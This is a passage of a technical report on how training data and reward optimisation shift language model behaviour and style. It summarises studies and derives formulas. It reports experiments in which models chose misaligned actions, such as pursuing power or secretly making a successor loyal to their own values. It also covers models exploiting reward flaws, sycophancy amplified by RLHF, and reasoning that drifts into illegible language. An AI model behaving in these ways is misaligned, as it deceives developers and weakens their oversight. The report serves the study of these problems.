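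The researchers pretrained one model on the ordinary corpus. For another, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI and about hostile non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. They pretrained further models on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AI systems facing high-stakes decisions either did what their developers would want (aligned behaviour) or pursued their own power and survival (misaligned behaviour). Every model then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO.

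Each test question offered two possible actions. In one, a model designing its successor must choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents. For both columns, the prompts told the model it was an AI.

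| Pretraining text | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Aligned documents added only at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned documents added only at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Adding aligned documents throughout pretraining lowered the rate by 35.5 points in the base model and by 28.6 points after post-training, so about 80% of the effect remained. With no system prompt, about 60% remained. The effect of removing text about AI was less robust, and between 30% and 70% of it remained, depending on the system prompt.

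Changing 1% of the text can change an answer by 35 points because the average that matters is over text resembling the prompt, and very little ordinary text describes an AI making this kind of choice. Suppose such text is 0.05% of the corpus, split evenly between good and bad behaviour. Adding 1% of good examples would reduce the bad share of that text from 50% to about 2%. The experiments with fiction support this explanation. Stories about virtuous AI companions, mostly in low-stakes settings, had much less effect than documents about the situations in the test. However, the aligned documents also worked on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, reducing the base model's rate of bad behaviour from 40% to 6%.

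*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier work. Documents stating that language models exploit flaws in their rewards made models exploit such flaws more, and documents stating the opposite made them do it less.

The effect of the misaligned documents is harder to interpret. Compared with ordinary text, adding them throughout training made the base model slightly worse but the finished model much better. Both models were worse when the documents were added only at the end. Each condition had a single training run, so chance could explain some of this, but another experiment found the same kind of reversal with two runs per condition.

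In that experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the mix, depending on the version. They scored the toxicity of the models' completions from 0 to 100. These are the scores on Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out abuse.

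| 4chan share | Base model | With SFT | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 10% | 46.1 | 25.8 | 13.0 |

The 4chan posts made the base model more toxic, as the mixture account predicts, but they also made the toxicity much easier to remove. DPO lowered the toxicity score by 33 points for the model that had seen 4chan and by less than 2 points for the clean model, so the 4chan model ended up less toxic. Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on more examples of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without disturbing much else. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the 4chan model's internal activations than from the clean model's, which supports this explanation.

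Removing text also has mixed results. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that when documents related to biological threats are filtered out, a model still lacks that knowledge after attempts to restore it, but filtering out toxic text doesn't give lasting protection against toxic behaviour. A style is probably more like toxicity, since it doesn't depend on a limited set of facts found only in certain documents.

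### Whether a style would survive post-training

The effect of the pretraining text may have persisted through Tice and colleagues' post-training because the post-training data hardly covered the behaviour they tested. Its safety examples dealt mainly with harmful requests from users, while the test was about AI systems seeking power. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried post-training that did cover the behaviour being tested.

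Researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with over 100 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship for a trade route. When following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same choice in these examples, the model later followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of the examples, or 2%, clearly favoured profit, that figure fell to 13%, though the model's answers to questions about the charter still endorsed it.

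In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Gemma model on the ambiguous choices with either SFT or RL. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34% over a control model with SFT, but by only 8% with RL and no written reasoning. The size of the effect therefore also depends on the kind of post-training, even when the examples don't contradict what the model learned before.

Fortier and colleagues found a similar threshold. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on just under a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model didn't pick it up and kept writing about rivers. They conclude that SFT can amplify a preference from pretraining but can't introduce one. Their results don't quite support that, because the model did learn an implausible metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it, which is still under 1% of the examples.

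These results suggest that a style learned in pretraining is easier to override than a disposition about unusual situations. Every answer in the SFT data shows the model how to write, but the data may contain no examples of how to treat its successor. Answers in a different style should therefore replace the style of the web text fairly easily, and that style would survive mainly where the answers share it. This is an inference, because none of these experiments measured displacement in embedding space or compared writing styles. Tice and colleagues gave their base models a personality questionnaire, and the scores on the five standard traits barely differed, which suggests that text about AI changes behaviour mainly in the situations it describes.

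### How the effects of a reward return as text

Published text increasingly includes the output of earlier models, and developers trained most of those models with rewards. Visokay and colleagues measured the increase in AI-generated text using 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran AI-text detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' errors, which they estimated from labelled examples and from crawls made before 2022, when hardly any page could have contained AI-generated text.

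By August 2026, language models had written or edited text on about 24% of web pages. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 before January 2025. The faster rate implies a share of roughly 11% at the start of 2025, so the amount of such text in a crawl depends heavily on its date.

The share also depends on the kind of page:

| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
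|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most-linked domains | 11.6% |
| Least-linked domains | 27.5% |

The Reuters Institute article gives a much higher figure, a narrow majority, but only for new articles. A crawl also contains years of older pages, so both figures can be right.

These figures are shares of crawled pages, and a training set can contain a higher or lower share of AI text. Developers who prefer well-linked or institutional sites will end up with less of it, while those who use a classifier that favours pages resembling a chatbot's answers could end up with more.

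To see what the loop does to a shift, suppose that reward training always moves a model's outputs by $r$ from where its training text left them, and that a share $s$ of each corpus comes from the previous generation of models. The shift of generation $t$ from human text is then

$$d_t = r + s\,d_{t-1}.$$

With $r = 1$ and $s = 0.24$, the shift is 1 in the first generation, 1.24 in the second and 1.30 in the third, and it levels off at about 1.32, about a third larger than it would be without the loop. A new model trained on the same corpus without any reward would inherit a shift of about 0.24 from the first generation. This inherited shift would be smaller if many of the pages were human text with light edits. Rewards may also add less once the text has shifted.

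But 24% is the share in the whole crawl, and the share among texts that look like answers to a user's request could be far higher. In distillation, where one model learns from another's answers, $s$ is close to 1 and the new model inherits nearly the whole shift. Tice and colleagues used Olmo 3's instruction mixture for SFT, and 302,406 of its 2.15 million conversations come from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs. By imitating these logs, the new models could learn any style that OpenAI's raters had encouraged.

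When a recent base model answers like a chatbot after "Sure! Happy to help.", it may be imitating actual chatbots whose output was in its training text. A shift in such a model is therefore weak evidence that human writing caused the shift. The same problem affects Fortier and colleagues' evidence on metaphors. Repeating the experiment on a base model trained only on text from before 2022 would show how much of the convergence comes from human text.

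### Similarity between different companies' models

The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all moved the student essays in a similar direction. Although each company curates its own corpus, the corpora overlap, so training text could explain the shared direction without another cause such as similar raters. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) names large web collections derived from Common Crawl as a likely reason why models answer alike, along with overlapping fine-tuning procedures.

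Models could even resemble one another without sharing any documents, because different samples of a language have similar statistics. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that both simple word embeddings and large language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. They derived the circle from how often pairs of months occur together, which depends on how far apart the months are in the calendar. The circle persisted after they removed every sentence that mentions two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the season. This shows that separately trained models can acquire the same structure from text alone, though the finding concerns their internal representations rather than the style of their outputs.

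The best-known measurement of similar outputs is in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reports an average embedding similarity of 71–82% between different models' answers to open-ended questions. The paper describes the cause as unclear and suggests shared data pipelines or contamination with synthetic text. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined the data and found that much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. The original study had no human answers for comparison, so its figures don't show that models resemble one another more than people do. The essay-revision study is better evidence on this point because it includes a human comparison.

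Fortier and colleagues' base models give some direct support to the idea that shared training text is a cause, since none of them had been through post-training. After the helpful opening, "shadow" was the most common metaphor for doubt in all three models, and "bridge" was the most common for language. But agreement was far from complete. The most common metaphor for time was a river in Llama and a thief in the other two, and the most common for nostalgia was different in each model.

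According to the Reuters Institute article, Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University hypothesise that raters slightly prefer some of the words that chatbots now overuse, and that training amplifies this preference. If several companies hire raters with similar tastes, their models will also shift in similar ways, even if their training corpora don't overlap. Similarity between finished models is therefore not enough to tell whether text or reward caused the shift. A more useful comparison would take base models trained on separate corpora that predate ChatGPT and give each the same few examples of revision. If these models shifted human drafts in the same direction, neither raters nor chatbot text could be the cause.

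## How optimising a reward produces a shift

Reward training changes how often a model gives answers that it could already give. If formal answers score higher than informal ones, they become more common, and the average embedding of the model's outputs moves towards them. The size and direction of that move depend on both the reward and how the model wrote before reward training, which it learned from its training text. We can calculate the size and direction if we assume that training finds the best trade-off between earning a high reward and staying close to the starting model.

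### The ideal result of reward training

If developers maximise the reward alone, the model may end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Many recipes therefore include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to some prompt, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that answer. Training looks for new probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

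$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward of the new model's answers. The second is a penalty containing the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over those answers, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. A large optimisation strength $\beta$ makes the penalty small, so the model can move further.

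To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,\exp(\beta\,r(y))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(\beta r)],$$

where the normalising constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this definition for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

Only the second part depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. So ideal reward training multiplies each answer's old probability by $\exp(\beta r)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

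Only differences in reward matter here, since adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. In the most common kind of reward model, a difference of 1 means raters would choose the higher-reward answer about 73% of the time.

Papers usually call $\pi_0$ the base model, but it has often already been through SFT. In that case, its tendencies come from the SFT answers as well as the pretraining text.

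Suppose formal answers receive a reward 1 point higher than informal ones. Training then multiplies the odds of a formal answer by $\exp(\beta)$, which is 2.72 at $\beta = 1$ and 7.39 at $\beta = 2$. If 60% of the starting model's answers are formal, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Training at $\beta = 1$ raises the odds to 4.08 to 1, which means 80% of answers are formal.

| Formal answers before training | At β = 1 | At β = 2 |
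|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 45% |
| 60% | 80% | 92% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The same reward at the same strength raises the share of formal answers by 13, 20 or 0.6 percentage points, depending on how often the starting model gave them. If the starting model never gave a formal answer, no reward would produce one.

The table also shows how text and reward can interact. Suppose a developer skews the training text so that the share of formal answers rises from 10% to 60%, a gain of 50 points. Rewarding the original model instead raises the share by 13 points. Doing both raises it to 80%, a gain of 70 points, which is 7 more than the two separate gains combined. In log-odds, however, the effects add exactly, with 2.6 from the text and 1 from the reward. Whether the two causes interact therefore depends partly on the scale. An average embedding depends on shares rather than log-odds, so the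 interaction will appear in measurements of displacement.

### A shift as a covariance

The same formula gives the change in any feature that we can measure in an answer, such as its number of contractions. Call the feature $g(y)$. Its average under the new model is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\exp(\beta r)]/Z$. Subtracting the old average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\ \exp(\beta r)\big)}{Z}.$$

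Models trained on human feedback (RLHF) often become more sycophantic, meaning that they agree more with a user's mistaken beliefs. To explain this, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that sycophancy increases when answers that agree with such beliefs are over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers.

If $g$ is 1 for a formal answer and 0 for an informal one, the change in the share of formal answers is

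$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $p$ is the starting share, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $\exp(\beta r)$ among formal and informal answers. For the model that starts at 60%, this is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 1.72 / 2.03$, or 20 points, as in the table. The factor $p(1-p)$ is only 0.0099 when $p$ is 99%, so a model that already writes almost everything formally barely moves.

When $\beta$ is small, $\exp(\beta r)$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the change in $g$ is approximately $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, r)$. A feature becomes more common if it tends to occur in high-scoring answers. In the example, the approximation gives a rise of 24 points at $\beta = 1$, fairly close to the true 20. At $\beta = 2$ it gives 48, which would put the share of formal answers above 100%.

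For stronger training there is an exact result for the slope:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g, r).$$

The covariance is now taken under the partly trained model, so it changes as the model's answers change, and a feature can even reverse direction. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a case in which a few answers of the generally worse kind score extremely well. For example, suppose every formal answer earns 1, while 95% of informal answers earn 0 and the other 5% earn 3. Formal answers score higher on average, so training at first raises their share, from 60% to 68% at $\beta = 1$. By $\beta = 2$, the high-scoring informal answers have become so common that the share of formal answers has fallen to 34%. A short or cautious training run may therefore be a poor guide to which way a longer one would move the model.

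### The direction in embedding space

Shapira and colleagues don't apply their theorem to embeddings, but it holds for any bounded measurement, including each coordinate of an embedding. Applying it to all the coordinates at once gives a displacement vector:

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(e(y),\ \exp(\beta r)\big)}{Z} \approx \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(e(y),\ r\big).$$

Its separate dependence on text and reward is easiest to see if the reward is a weighted sum of coordinates, $r = w \cdot e(y)$. For small $\beta$, the displacement is then

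$$\Delta \approx \beta\,\Sigma\,w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the table of covariances between the coordinates of the starting model's answers. The training text largely determines $\Sigma$, because it determines which features vary and which ones occur together. The reward determines $w$.

Suppose one coordinate measures how formal an answer is and the other measures how balanced its conclusion is. Both have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6 because formal texts in the corpus tend to reach balanced conclusions. One company rewards only formality, so $w = (1, 0)$, and its model moves along (1, 0.6). Another company rewards only balance, so $w = (0, 1)$, and its model moves along (0.6, 1). The two reward vectors are at right angles, but the cosine between the displacements is 0.88. If the covariance were zero, the displacements would be at right angles too.

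Models from different companies could therefore move in similar directions even if their raters had different tastes, provided the models learned similar correlations from their training text. But the text alone doesn't produce this movement away from the starting model. If the second company penalised balance instead of rewarding it, its model would move in the opposite direction.

The theorem applies to one prompt at a time. For the shift to be consistent, $\Sigma w$ has to point in a similar direction for many prompts. This is plausible for style, since formal and balanced writing may go together in essays about both cars and school uniforms, but a reward for accurate content favours different facts for each prompt. Suppose the displacement for each of 86 prompts has a style part of length 1, always in the same direction, and a content part of length 3 in a random direction. Averaged over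 all the prompts, the style part still has length 1, while the content part shrinks to about 0.3. Style can therefore dominate the mean displacement even if it makes up a small part of what the reward measures.

The starting point of $\Delta$ is the average output of the starting model, not a human draft. The displacement from a draft $d$ to the average output of the finished model is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e(y)] - e(d)}_{\text{before reward training}} + \underbrace{\Delta}_{\text{during reward training}}.$$

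Researchers with access to both checkpoints can measure the two parts separately. The second part still isn't purely an effect of the reward, because $\Delta$ depends on $\Sigma$.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also apply a reward without changing the weights. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of a feature then changes by

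$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\ U^{N-1}\big),$$

where $U$ is the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. This describes best-of-N exactly and doesn't assume ideal training. If every formal answer outscores every informal one, the user sees an informal answer only when all $N$ are informal. A starting share of 60% then becomes 84% with two samples and 97% with four.

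The researchers tested whether reward differences predict the direction of the change. Their prompts were factual questions, often with a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with a reward model. They then ran best-of-N with a different model. Agreement increased with $N$ on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and decreased where corrections had scored higher.

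This is a modest test, because best-of-N is bound to return answers that the reward model scores highly. It does show that a score difference measured on one model's answers can predict the direction of the shift in another model's. The researchers also note that they used different system prompts to obtain agreement and corrections, so the two sets of answers may differ in tone, and the reward model's scores may partly reflect that.

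### A preference for familiar text

The reward itself can depend on how probable an answer already is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to prefer familiar text when quality is equal, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be more truthful. As a measure of familiarity they use the log-probability of a text under the base model:

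$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\,\log \pi_0(y).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Substituting this reward into the formula for ideal training gives

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha\beta}\,\exp\big(\beta\,r_{\text{true}}(y)\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues write the exponent as $1 + \alpha/\beta$ because their $\beta$ is the penalty weight, which is $1/\beta$ in this report's notation.

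When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their old probabilities to a power above 1. Three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5% with an exponent of 2, and 87%, 11% and 2% with an exponent of 4. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect, but it acts on each token rather than on whole answers.

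The exponent applies to the probability of each individual answer, not to the total probability of a kind of answer. Suppose a model asked for a metaphor about time gives the same one in 20% of its answers and otherwise picks evenly among 80 others, each with a probability of 1%. With an exponent of 2, the most common metaphor rises from 20% to 83%, because it was more common than any other single metaphor, though much less common than the other 80 combined.

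Typicality bias could therefore explain the loss of variety that imitation alone can't. It can also shift the average output if the most probable answers lie to one side of that average. In that case, the reward doesn't favour any particular style in itself. It moves outputs towards the answers that the training text made most probable, so the text determines the direction of the shift.

The researchers tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They then measured how probable each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and estimated how well the difference in probability predicted which answer raters found more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, with standard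 errors of 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in probability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

They also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was more probable in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of these datasets, so not all of this evidence concerns human raters.

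The correlation is well supported, but its interpretation is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may also be more predictable, so part of $\alpha$ could reflect quality rather than a preference for familiar text. Either way, any reward that rises with an answer's probability will sharpen the distribution.

The size of the effect is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ using the *average* log-probability per token, while their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the whole is $L$ times the average, so the exponent that matches their measurement is

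$$1 + \frac{\alpha\beta}{L}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.57$, $\beta = 1$ and an answer of 200 tokens, the exponent is 1.003, not 1.57. The bias can still matter. If one answer's average log-probability per token is 1 higher than another's, its odds against the other answer increase by a factor of 1.8. But an ordinary feature with a moderate weight would have the same effect, and this isn't enough to collapse a model onto a single answer unless $\beta$ is large. Taken literally, the formula would also favour very short answers, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer.

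More preference data wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can keep it, since the reward correctly reproduces what raters prefer. The same paper finds that SFT has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. Depending on the model and dataset, fine-tuned models can be more or less varied than their target text, and fine-tuning can bring their variety closer to the target whether it starts too low or too high.

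### Features that the reward doesn't score

A reward can shift a style that it doesn't measure. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the starting model's answers are correct. Of these, 70% are formal, compared with 40% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the model learned correct solutions mostly from textbooks. Overall, 55% of the answers are formal. At $\beta = 1$, the share of correct answers rises to 73% and the share of formal answers to 62%. Ideal optimisation can't raise the formal share above 70%, however strong the training, because that is the share among correct answers.

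It is possible to cancel such a side effect. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops a feature from becoming more common, which is to subtract

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

from the reward of every answer that has the feature, provided that $\lambda$ is positive. In this example $\lambda$ is about 0.29. Formality then stays at 55%, and the share of correct answers reaches 71% instead of 73%. They derived the correction for sycophancy and haven't tested it in training. It also requires a reliable way to detect the feature, which is difficult for style.

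A different kind of drift can occur in the parts of an answer that the reward doesn't score. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study RL with checkable answers (RLVR), where the score depends only on the final answer, not the written reasoning before it. Some models trained this way write reasoning that people find hard to follow. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model's language. They prove that this divergence is unbounded under RLVR but bounded under SFT, because SFT also trains the model to imitate the reasoning.

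Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the proof shows drift is possible but doesn't show that training causes it. The proof is also about training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, the ideal formula limits drift. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can fall by more than a factor of $\exp(\beta)$, so the model's drift can exceed that of the starting model by at most $\beta$. A feature unrelated to the reward has zero covariance with $\exp(\beta r)$ and doesn't move on average, so drift in such a feature must come from differences between real training and the ideal.

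To look for drift in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times with SFT and five times with RL. Three small chat models then read part of the trained models' reasoning, without the question, and tried to guess the final answer. Legibility was measured by how often they guessed correctly. In a second test, the readers were the other runs of the same model trained with the same method. The last two columns of the table give legibility after RL minus legibility after SFT, so a negative number means the RL model's reasoning was harder to follow.

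| Model | Correct before training | After SFT | After RL | Legibility to chat models | Legibility between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 63% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was correct, because the untrained models often answered a question and then carried on with new ones, while the scoring program read only the last answer. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve them. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a task requires new behaviour. The differences in legibility to the chat models were almost the same when checkpoints with similar accuracy were compared, so accuracy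 doesn't explain them.

Three models aren't enough to establish that the novelty of the task is what matters, since Qwen differs from the other two in many other ways. The legibility scores also only compare RL with SFT. SFT trained every run to imitate the same worked solutions, which could make its reasoning easier to follow and its runs more alike, even if RL changed little.

If the interpretation is right, this second kind of drift can't explain a consistent shift. Sullivan and Koller infer from the last column that separate RL runs of Llama and Gemma drifted in different directions. Averaged over many runs, such drifts would tend to cancel out. Drift caused by a correlation with the reward should repeat, because every run starts from the same model with the same correlations. Repeating a training run with different random seeds would help researchers tell the two kinds of drift apart.

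Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward that a model can reach. By their measure, a model that never writes wrong answers has infinite drift, even if every sentence it writes is plain English, because people sometimes write wrong answers. The proof therefore doesn't imply that accuracy requires odd language. Evidence is mixed on whether limiting drift reduces performance in practice. Sullivan and Koller cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1, who found that a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a result from a small model in which rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency restored it with no loss of accuracy.

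### Where real training departs from the ideal

The exponential formula treats each prompt separately and assumes that training can give every answer exactly the right probability. Real models use the same weights for all prompts, so a habit that training rewards in business letters may also appear in messages of condolence. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limits on the model and on computation can change the predicted effects. Developers also have to learn the reward from a limited number of comparisons, so the reward model can overrate some answers. Strong training can favour these answers because $\exp(\beta r)$ gives so much weight to the highest scores.

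Another difference is that RL learns only from the answers the model writes during training, known as rollouts. Suppose a kind of answer starts with a probability of 1% and earns a reward 1 higher than the others. At $\beta = 5$, the ideal formula raises its share to 60%. But if the model writes eight answers to each prompt, only about 8% of prompts will produce at least one answer of this kind, and training can't reinforce it on the rest. Sullivan and Koller describe a similar problem when a task is too hard. Correct answers are then so rare that training provides little signal and the weights can't move far. They give this as the reason Gemma drifted less than Llama.

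A rare style is more likely to be sampled during training than a rare answer to one question, because the style can appear in response to many prompts. Over 100,000 prompts with eight answers each, a style with a 1% probability would appear about 8,000 times. A rare answer that suits only one prompt may never appear, and it becomes even less likely as training reinforces the answers that do. Limited sampling can therefore favour what the starting model already wrote often, even if the raters have no preference for familiar text.

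## Where the reward gets its preferences

Developers build a reward model from comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs. They then take an existing language model, replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, and adjust the weights until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The reward model can then score any text, including kinds that no rater compared.

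The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that raters choose answer $y$ over answer $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(y') - r(y)\big)},$$

and training looks for the scores $r$ that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Suppose raters compare formal answers with informal ones that are otherwise equally good, and choose the formal answer 55% of the time. The best-fitting scores then differ by $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20, and ideal reward training multiplies the odds of a formal answer by $\exp(0.20\,\beta)$. The table shows the result for a model that starts out writing formally half the time.

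| Raters choose the formal answer | Reward gap | Formal answers at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 88% | 98% |

At β = 1, the model writes formally exactly as often as raters chose the formal answer. Stronger training exaggerates the raters' preference, so if a slight majority of them chose formal answers, the model can end up writing formally in a large majority of its answers.

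### How a rater bias becomes a reward gap

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so raters may prefer a feature in some pairs and reject it in others. Shapira and colleagues work out when such mixed preferences still produce a reward gap. Their example is sycophancy, but the argument applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks.

For one prompt, they pair each answer $y_1$ that agrees with the user's mistake with each answer $y_0$ that corrects it. The bias is the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer:

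$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

If the Bradley-Terry model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, the log-odds for each pair equal $r(y_1) - r(y_0)$. Averaging over the pairs shows that $B$ equals the difference in mean reward between the two groups, so agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when $B$ is positive.

$B$ can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose the corrections are all equally good, 90% of the agreeing answers beat them 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but $B$ is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about −0.09, because the rare, heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

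Like any average reward gap, $B$ predicts the direction of the shift only when training is weak. In this example, agreement becomes slightly less common when β is below about 0.1, but at β = 1 the odds of agreement rise by 35%, because training has nearly eliminated the absurd answers and favoured the rest.

A single score per answer also can't represent every pattern of preferences. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits all three choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the bias is +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that the gap is positive if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on the mixed pairs. With an average error of 2 percentage points and all probabilities between 10% and 90%, the bias must be above 0.22, which means raters choose agreement more than about 55.5%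 of the time. The proof gives no guarantee for smaller biases.

Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

In tests of three public reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking whether the language model was sure.

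This figure is the share of prompts with a positive gap, not the size of the gap, and it may overstate sycophancy. In one type of prompt, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is right. Another prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a false belief.

Corrections scored higher on the other 60–70% of prompts, so a reward like this wouldn't push all outputs in the same direction. A consistent shift is more likely to come from a feature that raises the score on nearly every prompt.

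### Preferences for surface features

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for preferences of this kind, using 100 questions for each of five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

To isolate a feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer, because any rewrite may introduce other changes. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

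The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models, two built from Gemma and two from Llama. The version with more of the feature scored higher in over 60% of pairs, including 89.5% for structure and 60.1% for length. On average, the models' rankings conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected from random choice. The conflict rate was about 15% for structure but over 50% for jargon and vagueness.

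The reward models' preference explains a shift better than its conflict with human judgement does. People's preference for lists was nearly as strong as the reward models', so rewarding lists matches human judgement fairly well, but it would still make almost every answer more list-like.

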